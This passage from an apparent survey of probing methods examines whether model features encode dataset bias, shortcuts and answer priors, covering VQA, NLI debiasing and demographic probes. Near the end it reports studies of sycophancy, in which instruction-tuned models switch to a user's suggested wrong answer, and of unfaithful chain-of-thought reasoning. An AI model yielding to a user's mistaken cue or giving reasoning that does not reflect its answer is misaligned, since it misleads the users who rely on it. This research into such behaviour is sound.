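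These false positives became the "object" class for a second probe, so the second car probe, for example, trained on no images of cars. On 200 new images, half of them with the real object, the second probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for chance. The two probes for each object also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the original probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

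Some of that similarity comes from the design, because the first probe chose the second probe's training images. The 74% is harder to attribute to the design, since the test used real examples of the object. Visualizations also supported the finding that the original probes relied on surroundings. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe often responded to the upper image corners, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

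The same procedure could test a bias representation. Researchers could collect questions that a probe wrongly answers with "tennis" and use them to train a second probe. If the second probe picked out questions whose correct answer is "tennis", the first must rely partly on things that go along with tennis, such as the question type or a grassy background. That would be a failure for an object probe, but it would be evidence that features meant to capture dataset bias do capture it.

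*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a stricter standard for studies of benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. One way to detect contamination is to train a probe to tell suspect questions from questions the model cannot have seen. But the two sets may also differ in topic, length or style, and any such difference can raise the probe's accuracy. Braun therefore requires two main controls. The first repeats the analysis with random labels to expose errors in the procedure. The second is the best classifier researchers can build from surface differences, using word and character patterns, text length and the probabilities an unrelated language model assigns to the text. Excess separability is the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's.

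Braun then found that the difference itself can mislead. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest excess across layers should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time. The rate was 3% when the surface classifier had 96 features, the same number as the probe, but 53% with 400 features and 99% with 1,200. Adding features without adding data lowered the surface classifier's accuracy from 65% to 57%, and this drop alone made the probe seem better.

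The final protocol avoids this by testing how accuracy changes from layer to layer, which cancels out the surface classifier's score. A bias representation usually comes from one place in the model, so testing one requires controls of equal size instead of a comparison between layers.

Controls also add uncertainty. In Braun's tests on real language models, the correction for surface differences varied more between random splits of the data than the test allowed for. Including that variation raised the one significant result from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745, and Braun reports no contamination in any of the models. A single run of a control is therefore not enough, especially when the probe's accuracy is only a point or two higher.

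### When a probe finds nothing

Low probe accuracy can mean that the information is absent or that the test was too weak to find it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) develops a theory of this for probes that detect demographic information in language models. The probes use a model's features for a sentence to predict, for example, whether the sentence is about a man or a woman. Only some sentences contain a marker such as "man" or "woman", and the rest are neutral and have random labels.

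The theory assumes that the features of marked sentences form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each group, with the neutral sentences halfway between them. The separation s is the distance between the cluster centers in standard deviations. The purity α is the share of sentences that are marked. Hai and Li score a probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sentence from one group above a random sentence from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

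When one sentence comes from each group, both have markers with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)². The best possible AUC is the average over these cases:

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Hai and Li call this the purity law. At a separation of 8 with 30% of the sentences marked, it gives

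0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 ≈ 0.754.

The markers here are almost perfectly distinguishable, but the score is only about 0.75 because nearly half of the pairs contain no marker. Under these assumptions, a nonlinear probe cannot do better either.

Hai and Li probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence had a demographic marker, the probe's AUC rounded to 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, although the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40. When only 30% of 300 sentences had a marker, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Both tests used the same models, so a drop of this size doesn't necessarily mean that a model encodes less demographic information.

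The purity law also shows how much data a test needs. If the features are unrelated to the labels, the AUC on n₊ and n₋ new examples from the two groups averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)].

With 50 examples from each group, the standard deviation of the AUC at chance is 0.058. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires an AUC of at least 0.595, which is 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5. To detect the signal 80% of the time, the true AUC has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher, at about 0.644. At a separation of 8, the purity law gives an AUC of 0.644 when about 16% of the sentences have markers. If fewer do, a test with 100 examples will miss the signal more than 20% of the time, even with the best possible probe.

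Hai and Li also give a shorter formula for the threshold, α* ≈ 2.05 (1.645 + 0.842)/(s√n), which gives about 6%. This approximation is meant for weak signals and is far too low at a separation of 8. With 6% marked, the best AUC is 0.558, and the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. In the full calculation, using 1,000 examples lowers the threshold from 16% to about 5%.

This theory concerns demographic markers with two groups each, and Hai and Li did not extend it to tasks with thousands of answers. Its assumptions are only approximate even for demographic information. A gender probe trained on marked sentences could partly sort "neutral" sentences about professions by the profession's gender stereotype, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87.

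Dilution affects tests on VQA too, though. Suppose a shortcut like the one from "bananas" to "yellow" raises a probe's accuracy by 30 points on the 2% of questions where it applies. Overall accuracy then rises by only 0.6 points. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy near 25%, the standard deviation from chance is about 1.4 points, so the shortcut would almost certainly go unnoticed in the overall score. Researchers can find it by testing only the questions where it applies. The answer prior is easier to detect because every question has a type.

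### Controls for a test of the answer distribution

Testing whether bias features encode the answer distribution requires several comparison probes, all with the same design and training questions, and each trained several times. The main comparison should use questions held out from the training set, because on the VQA-CP test set a probe that has learned the prior is hard to distinguish from one that has learned nothing.

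One comparison probe trains on the question type alone, which shows how well the prior predicts answers without any features from the model. Two more train on shuffled features. Shuffling the features among all the training questions leaves the probe with only the overall answer frequencies. Shuffling them only among questions of the same type is equivalent to shuffling the answers within each type, so it keeps the features' information about the type and removes any other information they carry about the answer. The table lists the expected results on held-out training questions, in accuracy or preferably in loss.

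| What the bias features hold | Compared with features shuffled among all questions | Compared with question type alone | Compared with features shuffled within types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the answer | Same | Worse | Same |
| Part of the question type | Better | Worse | Same |
| The full question type and nothing more | Better | Same | Same |
| The question type and details of the question or image | Better | Better | Better |

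Features could also lose some information about the question type but keep some details of the image. These effects might cancel out, so that the bias features only match the accuracy of the question type alone, but they would still do better than features shuffled within types. Patil and colleagues' probe scored 25% on their confounder features, which could fit more than one row.

The claim about the answer distribution predicts the result in the third row, but features that merely record the question type would also produce it, as in the tennis example. Only description length, which measures the speed of learning, might distinguish the two. If the result falls in the last row, researchers can recompute the features with each question paired with a random image and train a new probe. Whatever part of the advantage over the question type remains comes from details of the question's wording,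 and the rest came from the image.

The remaining two controls help show where the information came from. The first uses random features of the same size, for example from an untrained copy of the network that produces the bias features. An untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and a probe can learn from that. If the probe does equally well on the random features, training did not make the answers easier to predict. If it does better on the bias features, training helped. If it does worse on them, training removed information, which is compatible with the claim as long as the bias features still encode the question type.

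The second control uses unbiased features compressed to the same dimension with the same method. A researcher could get these by training the same model with examples weighted so that all the answers to a question type count equally. Without this control, low entropy in the probe's answers could come from compression alone. If the probe's answers are equally concentrated and equally close to the training prior for both sets of features, the method for isolating bias has made no visible difference. If the answers from the bias features are closer to the training prior for each question type, and the two probes are equally accurate, the bias features lean toward that prior more than compression would explain. If the answers from the unbiased features are closer, the bias features probably capture something other than the answer distribution, such as a visual shortcut.

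## Comparisons of biased and debiased models with the same probe

A probe's score on one model is easier to interpret when compared with its score on another. If researchers train the same probe, with the same examples and labels, on an ordinary model and on a debiased version of it, any reliable difference in score comes from the features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) made this comparison on language models in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. Debiasing usually made the models' answers less biased, but it also made the bias easier to decode from their features.

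### Three shortcuts in language inference

The main task was natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Mendelson and Belinkov used two NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and a fact-checking dataset called FEVER, in which a model judges whether some evidence supports a claim. They studied three shortcuts:

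- **Negation words.** A hypothesis that contains a word such as "no" or "never" is often a contradiction. Their list had 27 such words.
- **Overlap.** If every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, in any order, the premise usually entails it. "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" are an exception.
- **Subsequence.** The same is true if the hypothesis appears inside the premise in the same word order. An exception is "The judge near the lawyer smiled", which contains "the lawyer smiled".

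The probe predicts whether a shortcut's rule applies to an example, not whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A short program can check each rule, so the probe's labels come directly from the text. For each shortcut, Mendelson and Belinkov collected all the examples that fit the rule and an equal number that did not. A probe that learns nothing scores about 50%, and it cannot do better by always predicting a common label, such as "yes" in VQA.

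The models were all versions of BERT with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A linear probe received the feature vector that BERT's classification layer uses to make predictions. Besides accuracy, Mendelson and Belinkov measured compression, the ratio of the description length under a uniform code to the description length with the probe. Higher compression means the shortcut is easier to extract. They trained each model with five random seeds and included three baselines: BERT with random weights, pretrained BERT without training on the task, and BERT fine-tuned on the task in the ordinary way.

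### How the debiasing objectives work

Each debiasing method used a bias model to guide the training of the main model. Some bias models received only hand-picked features or only the hypothesis. Others were weak models that received the full text, either a 4.4-million-parameter TinyBERT or a BERT trained on at most 3,000 examples.

*Debiased focal loss* gives less weight to examples that the bias model gets right:

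L = −(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p_b is 0.9 and 0.64 if p_b is 0.2, so the second example counts 64 times as much.

*Product of experts* multiplies the main model's probability for each answer by the bias model's, rescales the products to add up to one, and trains the combination to be correct. If the bias model already gives the right answer, the main model has little left to learn from that example. Only the main model is used at test time.

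*Confidence regularization* uses an ordinary trained model as a teacher. It lowers the confidence of the teacher's predictions on examples that are easy for the bias model, then trains a new model to match the adjusted predictions.

None of these objectives penalizes the main model for encoding the shortcut, and product of experts can reward it. The combined prediction is best when it equals the true probability of each answer, p(y|x). The main model's prediction must then be proportional to p(y|x)/p_b(y|x), so it generally depends on the bias model's prediction. The shortcut cancels out only if it is independent of the rest of the evidence given the answer. Word overlap is unlikely to meet that condition because how much word order matters depends on whether the sentences share the same words.

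### Less biased answers, more decodable overlap

Mendelson and Belinkov measured bias in the answers with HANS, a test set in which the hypothesis always overlaps with the premise. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs whose premise does not entail the hypothesis. A model that predicted entailment whenever the hypothesis overlapped with the premise would score zero on these pairs.

| Model trained on MNLI | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy (%) | Overlap: HANS accuracy (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS accuracy (%) |
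|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT trained first | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

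Ordinary fine-tuning already made overlap easier to decode, and debiasing made it easier still. The probe's training set for overlap had 18,542 examples, so the rise in compression from 3.2 to 4.9 shortens the message from about 5,800 bits to 3,800. All eight debiased models, including four not shown in the table, had higher compression and higher HANS accuracy than the ordinary model. The standard deviation of compression across seeds was 0.2 for the ordinary model and 0.3 for the debiased model that reached 4.9. The ordinary model's HANS accuracy varied much more, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

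Most overlapping pairs are entailments, so a probe that seems to detect overlap might instead be detecting the model's answer. Mendelson and Belinkov checked this by separately probing examples with the same correct answer, and found that the trends did not differ.

Debiasing might also have made the features more informative in general. To test this, the researchers probed the MNLI models for nine linguistic properties, such as verb tense and sentence length. Average compression was higher in the debiased models than in the ordinary model for all nine, but the differences were generally within the variation between runs. For tense, compression rose only from 2.38 to 2.52.

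As expected, strengthening the debiasing by raising γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4 made both overlap and subsequence easier to decode. This change in γ cuts the weight of an example with p_b = 0.9 from 0.1 to 0.0001.

### Correlations and exceptions

Mendelson and Belinkov also tested whether the debiased models with the largest gains on bias-resistant test sets had the most decodable shortcuts.

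| Shortcut | Dataset | Debiased models | Correlation between compression and gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negation words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but the samples are tiny. None of the seven is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of at least 0.811 with six models, 0.754 with seven and 0.707 with eight. The comparison with the ordinary model, which these correlations leave out, is stronger evidence.

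For negation words on MNLI, the case with the negative correlation, compression rose from 2.42 in the ordinary model to between 2.60 and 2.85 in all seven debiased models. But accuracy on hard examples was 76.7% for the ordinary model and ranged from 75.6% to 77.8% for the debiased models. Confidence regularization had the highest compression and an accuracy of 76.6%, so it made the shortcut more decodable without making the answers more robust.

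Two debiased models trained on SNLI show the reverse. The ordinary model had an overlap compression of 4.6 and a HANS accuracy of 48.4%. Confidence regularization lowered compression to 4.2 and raised accuracy to 62.0%. Focal loss with a separately trained TinyBERT lowered compression to 4.1 and raised accuracy to 55.7%.

Answers and probes therefore can't substitute for each other. A model can detect overlap but give it little weight. A probe will then find the shortcut even though the model's answers don't follow it.

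Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) showed how much can depend on the classification layer in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often the model correctly classified women and men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training, but 0.32 when they removed biographies from the training data until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

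Gender was still decodable from the balanced model's features, with a compression of 3.57, down from 4.12. When Orgad and colleagues froze those features and retrained only the classification layer on the original data, the correlation returned to 0.70. In another experiment, they kept RoBERTa frozen throughout, and balancing the data still reduced the bias in its predictions.

Among other ways of debiasing the data, removing names and gendered words lowered compression to 1.70, while duplicating examples to balance the data raised it to 8.52. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, also found changes in both directions. Additional training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, improved BERT-base's scores on three gender-bias benchmarks but raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63. Training BERT-large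 from the start on text with altered gender terms improved all three scores and lowered compression from 23.08 to 11.98.

### DCT: a method that lowered both

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, repeated the comparison with three existing methods, using TinyBERT as the bias model for all three. Each method increased compression for every shortcut and dataset tested, though sometimes only slightly. Confidence regularization raised overlap compression on SNLI from 4.39 to 5.20, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov had found a decrease. Their bias model for this method was a BERT trained on a small sample, which may explain the difference.

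Lyu and colleagues argue that the existing methods change how a model uses biased features without removing them. Their method, DCT ("debiasing contrastive learning"), acts on the features directly. It pulls each training example's features toward those of examples that have the same answer but differ as much as possible in their bias, chosen from a pool of examples that the bias model got confidently wrong. It also pushes the features away from those of an example that has a different answer but is most similar according to the bias model. Two overlapping pairs with different answers should therefore end up far apart, which makes overlap a less prominent feature.

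| Method, trained on MNLI | Overlap compression | Subsequence compression | Negation compression | HANS accuracy (%) | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 61.22 | 84.16 |
| Example reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 66.18 | 82.56 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 67.27 | 81.62 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 64.89 | 84.15 |
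| DCT | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 68.30 | 84.19 |

DCT was the only method that lowered compression, and it also had the highest accuracy on both test sets. It lowered compression on SNLI and FEVER too. Across the four debiasing methods in the table, the correlation between overlap compression and HANS accuracy is about −0.94. Four methods are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that accuracy can improve without the shortcut becoming more decodable.

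The HANS figures here include entailed pairs, and the gains are much smaller than those Mendelson and Belinkov reported for non-entailed pairs alone. A model can score well on non-entailed pairs by treating overlap as evidence against entailment, much as a model can gain on VQA-CP by avoiding common training answers. This requires detecting overlap, so the model's accuracy on those pairs and its compression could rise without better understanding of the sentences.

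DCT did not erase the shortcuts. A probe still detected overlap with 85.35% accuracy, down from 88.84%, and compression remained well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov found for pretrained BERT. When Lyu and colleagues replaced DCT's two ways of choosing examples with random selection, HANS accuracy fell to 63.24%. They do not report compression for that version, so it is unclear whether the shortcuts became less decodable because of how DCT chooses examples or because of contrastive training in general.

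### What DBR's bias model learns

These methods rely on a bias model, but high accuracy does not prove that this model has learned the bias. For example, the method in *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first trains BERT on the task, then estimates how much each word contributes to the correct answer. It passes encodings of the three highest-scoring words to a small bias model. After training on 2,000 MNLI examples, this model was 97.25% accurate on other examples from the MNLI training set.

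To see what it had learned, Li and colleagues measured the association between the selected words and each answer with local mutual information,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) log[p(l|w)/p(l)],

where w is a word and l an answer. The score is high for words that are both common and closely tied to the answer. For contradiction, the top words were "not" (0.0227), "no" (0.0223) and "never" (0.0117), which matches the known negation shortcut. The top words for entailment were "the" (0.0089) and "and" (0.0027), which say little about whether one sentence follows from another.

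The accuracy of 97.25% is suspiciously high, since BERT scores only 84.5% on new MNLI examples with the full text. A likely reason is that the words were chosen using the correct answer, so the selection reveals the answer. BERT had also trained on the examples used to test the bias model. The word associations have the same problem because Li and colleagues counted only selected words. One control would be to choose words by their contribution to a randomly assigned answer. If the bias model could then predict the random answer, its accuracy would partly reflect the selection procedure.

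DBR trains the main model to give similar predictions with and without the selected words. It masks these words more often in examples where the bias model's predictions are confident. DBR raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.6% and left MNLI accuracy at 84.5%. Li and colleagues did not probe the debiased model. Because the training compares predictions, the features could still encode negation as clearly as before.

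### Evidence from larger models

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five families of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study added misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, to multiple-choice questions. In four families, the pretrained version switched from the right answer to the cued one less than 4% as often as the tuned version. In the fifth, Qwen, the pretrained version switched more often.

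They then tested whether each version's features separated the questions on which the tuned model switched from those on which it resisted. For suggested answers, the AUC averaged 0.83 in the tuned versions and 0.70 in the pretrained ones, leaving out Qwen. For five other kinds of cue, it averaged 0.73 in the tuned versions and 0.54 in the pretrained ones. Biased answers and decodability rose together, unlike in most of Mendelson and Belinkov's results. But the tuned model's features have an advantage here because the labels are based on that model's answers. Mendelson and Belinkov's labels come from the text, so they give neither model an advantage.

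Results for social bias are also mixed:

- Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 before and after alignment training. In a word-association test where 50% would be unbiased, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. In a smaller Llama 3 model, alignment made the features for "black" and "white" less likely to represent race and more likely to represent color. Sun and colleagues measured this by inserting the features into another prompt, not with a probe.
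- *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) used probes to study gender bias with and without step-by-step reasoning. The effect of reasoning on the probes' scores varied between models and datasets.
- *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a debiasing method for vision-language models that replaces the 100 feature dimensions most closely tied to race, gender or age. Linear probes lost less than 1% of their accuracy and stayed far above chance.

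### Shortcuts named in advance

Mendelson and Belinkov's design can find only shortcuts that researchers have already described, so a model could lose its overlap bias and keep another bias that no probe tests for.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates part of the search. A language model reads unlabeled training examples and proposes patterns as short programs that return true or false. Statistical tests select the patterns associated with an answer, and further tests check whether a trained model relies on them. On MNLI, this method recovered the overlap and negation shortcuts and confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. The same programs could label examples for new probes, but any pattern the language model didn't propose would remain untested.

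The balanced probing sets also make a shortcut look more prominent than it is in ordinary data. Half the examples in the overlap set fit the rule, compared with only about 2.4% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. If a probe is 93% accurate on both overlapping and other pairs, only about a quarter of the pairs it flags in the full training set would overlap. Hai and Li make a similar point about tests in which every sentence carries a demographic marker.

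The design also does not test for an answer distribution. The NLI counterpart of p(a|t) is the share of overlapping pairs with each answer, which the probe never has to predict. Two models could represent overlap equally clearly even if only one associates it with entailment. The entropy of the probe's answers would not distinguish them, because half of the probe's training labels are positive whichever model supplies the features.

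## Probes trained to predict an answer distribution directly

Researchers can train a probe to predict an answer distribution directly. The probes described so far predict the answer to a question or some property of its text, and researchers then infer what the predictions imply about the distribution. Two recent studies of language models trained probes on the distribution itself, using each model's own answer frequencies as labels. Researchers could also use the answer frequencies in a training set as labels.

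### Predicting how often a model answers "yes"

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) studied yes/no questions that compare two things, such as "Is Ajay River located south of Salar de Arizaro?" The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answer is "no", and the answer to the reversed question is "yes". Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the original question in 198 of 200 attempts and "no" to the reversed one in 126 of 200. A consistent model would answer "yes" half the time across the two questions, but Gemini answered "yes" in at most 19% of attempts.

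The full collection has 4,834 pairs from 29 datasets of facts, such as film release dates and the latitudes of US cities. Each dataset has two question templates (for example, "released later than" and "released earlier than"), for a total of 58. In every template, "yes" is correct for exactly half the questions. A probe that only detected correct answers would therefore predict the same share of "yes" for every template.

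Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show why this precaution is useful. They trained probes to predict a model's final yes/no answer to individual questions from its features just before it began to reason. Across five models and four tasks, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.69 to 1.00. But the models answered 62% to 90% of the questions correctly, so a probe that only detected the correct answer would still have predicted many of theirs.

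Arcuschin and colleagues probed Llama 3.3 70B. For each template, they measured how often the model answered "yes" after reasoning step by step. They then trained linear probes to predict this share from the model's features for each question, recorded before any reasoning. All questions from one template had the same target. To test the probes, they left out both templates of one dataset, trained on the other 28 datasets and predicted the shares for the missing templates, repeating this for all 29. The score is the fraction of variance unexplained,

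FVU = Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²,

where y is the actual share of "yes" answers, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average share. Perfect predictions score zero, and predicting the average every time scores about 100%.

The best probe used features from layer 44 at a colon in the prompt. Its FVU was 32.99%, so its predictions accounted for about 67% of the variance between templates. If the templates' shares had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the typical error would be about 5.7 points. The FVU is probably optimistic, because it is the best result from 11 prompt positions and a range of layers from 20 to 80, with one random seed. The thousands of questions also had only 58 different targets.

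Leaving out whole datasets solves the "tennis" problem, in which a probe learns the usual answer for a question type from its training labels, because the probe never received the share for a held-out template. But it could still have learned the shares for very similar templates, since 18 of the 29 datasets ask about latitude or longitude in almost the same words. When the latitudes of US cities were left out, eight other latitude datasets remained. If Llama's answers are skewed the same way on all of them, the probe only had to recognize a "south of" question and output the share it had learned from the others.

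So the design doesn't show whether the probe decoded a stored preference or identified the kind of question. A simple baseline would predict each held-out share from the average share for the other templates with the same comparison, but Arcuschin and colleagues don't report one. A harder test would hold out all nine latitude datasets at once.

It also matters which colon the probe was trained at, which the paper doesn't specify. The published prompt has a colon after the topic ("about movies:") and before the question. Llama processes text from left to right, so its features at that colon can't contain anything about the question. A probe there could only recognize topics, and would make the same prediction for "later" and "earlier". The chart of the results includes a standard deviation for the predictions, which suggests that they varied within a template and that the probe was trained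 at a later colon.

Other probing studies have included text-only baselines. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly and compared them with classifiers trained on text features from a separate embedding model. The classifiers did slightly better than the probes on new questions from the same dataset but much worse on other datasets. A probe's advantage may therefore appear only when the test questions are substantially different from the training questions.

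Arcuschin and colleagues also measured GPT-4o-mini's share of "yes" answers for each template, so their data would allow another control. Researchers could train a second probe to predict GPT-4o-mini's shares from Llama's features. If the first probe only recognized kinds of question, the second should do about as well. If Llama's features store Llama's own preferences, they should predict Llama's shares better than GPT-4o-mini's, provided that the two models' preferences differ.

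### Predicting a reasoning model's first guess

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They argue that such a model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it has processed the question. To measure this guess, they made the model skip its reasoning and answer at once. They did this 64 times per question, with varied prompts, to get a distribution of "direct answers". This is similar to measuring a prior by withholding the image, except that they withheld the reasoning.

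The probing experiment used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and questions in Chinese about how many times a letter occurs in a word. The model's most common direct answer was correct for 17.3% of the questions, compared with 73.3% for its answers after reasoning.

Dang and colleagues averaged the model's features over the words of each question, at layer 24 of 48, and trained a two-layer network on them. The network gives a probability to each answer from 1 to 5. They trained it on 2,000 questions with the loss

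L = (1/N) Σ_i D(q_i‖p_i),

where q_i is the distribution of direct answers to question i and p_i is the network's prediction. As with cross-entropy, full training makes the average prediction match the average distribution of direct answers, whatever the features contain. The useful test is whether predictions are right for individual questions.

On 200 test questions, the network's top answer matched the model's most common direct answer 85% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. A similar network, trained on features recorded just before words such as "wait" in the reasoning, was right more than 72% of the time.

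The 85% is more informative because Dang and colleagues chose the questions so that the model's most common direct answer was correct for half of them and wrong for the rest. A network that only worked out the correct count would score 50%. To reach 85%, the trained network must have matched at least 70% of the model's wrong guesses.

The network could still have done this by learning patterns in the text. If the model tends to guess "2" for words of a certain length, the network can learn that pattern from the labels as long as the features reveal the word's length. It has about 1.3 million parameters, which is plenty to learn such rules. Dang and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained on the text alone, or how often each number was the most common direct answer. If "2" was the most common for 60% of the test questions, always predicting "2" would score 60%.

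The held-out questions are less useful here than in Arcuschin and colleagues' study. They came from the same letter-counting task as the training questions, so any pattern that links words to guesses in training would probably hold for them too. Training on letter counting and testing on a different kind of counting question would be more demanding.

Scoring only the top answer also ignores most of the distribution. Suppose a model's direct answers to a question are "2" 60% of the time and "3" 40% of the time. A prediction of 95% for "2" and 5% for "3" counts as correct, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.80 bits. Comparing the average divergence on the test questions with that of a network that always makes the same prediction would better measure how much of the distribution the features reveal.

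In another experiment, Dang and colleagues applied the model's own output layer to its internal features during reasoning, a technique called the logit lens. They counted how often a number word received a probability above 10% at points where the model was not about to write one. They did this for five groups of 100 questions, sorted by the most common direct answer. In each group, the number that matched this answer appeared more often than it did on average across the groups. The logit lens requires no trained probe, so this result cannot come from a probe learning its labels. But questions that lead the model to guess "3" may also have correct counts closer to 3, so some of these numbers could come from the counting itself.

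### Inferring a prior from output probabilities

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, estimate a model's prior without reading its internal features. They assume that a model's preference among K answers is the sum of a fixed prior and the evidence in the prompt. For prompt i, let y_i be the log of each answer's probability relative to the last answer. Then

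y_i = u + δ_i + noise,

where u is the prior in the same log-ratio form and δ_i is the evidence. They start from the assumption that u is near zero, which means no preference, and use Bayes' rule to find the value that best fits the model's outputs. Setting the derivative of their objective to zero gives

u = Σ_i (y_i − δ_i) / (m + τσ²),

where m is the number of prompts, σ² is the variance of the noise and τ sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward zero.

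In their experiments with language models, Cheng and colleagues treat the evidence as the same for all answers, so δ_i is zero. With many prompts, u is then close to the average of the log-ratios, which can differ from the average of the probabilities. For example, if a model choosing between two answers gives one of them a probability of 99% on one question and 40% on another, the average probability is 69.5%, but the inferred prior is about 89%.

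The experiments tested three small models on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. They used only questions whose context doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". Of the other two choices, one fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. A separate prior was estimated for each of six social categories.

The priors differed in ways that BBQ's standard bias score does not show. Gemma 3 4B had similar positive scores, meaning a lean toward stereotypes, for disability and religion. For disability, it gave little probability to "unknown" and a substantial amount to both other answers. For religion, it gave most of the probability to "unknown", and the score came from how it split the rest. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both had high scores for age, but Gemma favored the stereotyped answer over its opposite more strongly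 than Llama did. Gemma 3 1B often split its probability about equally between the two unsupported answers without giving a majority to "unknown".

The assumption of equal evidence is doubtful for "unknown", because a context that lacks information is a reason to choose it. If every prompt favors "unknown" to the same degree, the method counts that as part of the prior. The comparison between the other two answers is more reliable. In a test on artificial data with a known prior, the method recovered the prior even though prompts favored particular answers, but the evidence in that test was also known, so the method could subtract it.

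Cheng and colleagues stress that the prior summarizes the model's behavior and is not an object stored in the model. Their method estimates the size of a preference, whereas a probe can test whether a particular layer contains information about that preference.

### A held-out test for bias representations

The shares of "yes" answers, the direct answers and the inferred priors all describe how a model tends to answer, which may differ from the answer frequencies in its training data. When Cheng and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B to decode random letters, it strongly favored one shift of the alphabet. They suggest this might reflect the Caesar cipher's shift of 3, but they didn't compare the preference with counts from the training text. In VQA, researchers can count the training answers and use their frequencies as the probe's target.

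Yes/no questions are the easiest place to start because all their types share the same two answers. A probe couldn't learn to predict "tennis" for a held-out "what sport" type if that answer hardly ever appeared in the other types. The test would have four steps:

1. For each yes/no question type t, count the share of "yes" answers in the training set, p(yes|t).
2. Collect equal numbers of questions with the correct answers "yes" and "no" for each type, leaving out any that the model trained on.
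3. Set aside a family of similarly worded types, such as "is there a" and "are there any". Train a linear probe on the bias features of the remaining questions to predict p(yes|t).
4. Average the probe's predictions for each held-out type. Repeat for every family and calculate the FVU.

Without the second step, features that reveal the correct answers would also pass the test. If 90% of a type's questions have the answer "yes", a probe on accurate features would predict close to 90% "yes" even if the features stored no prior. In VQA-CP, the two answers to a type usually fall in different sets, so half the sample would come from held-out training questions and half from the test set.

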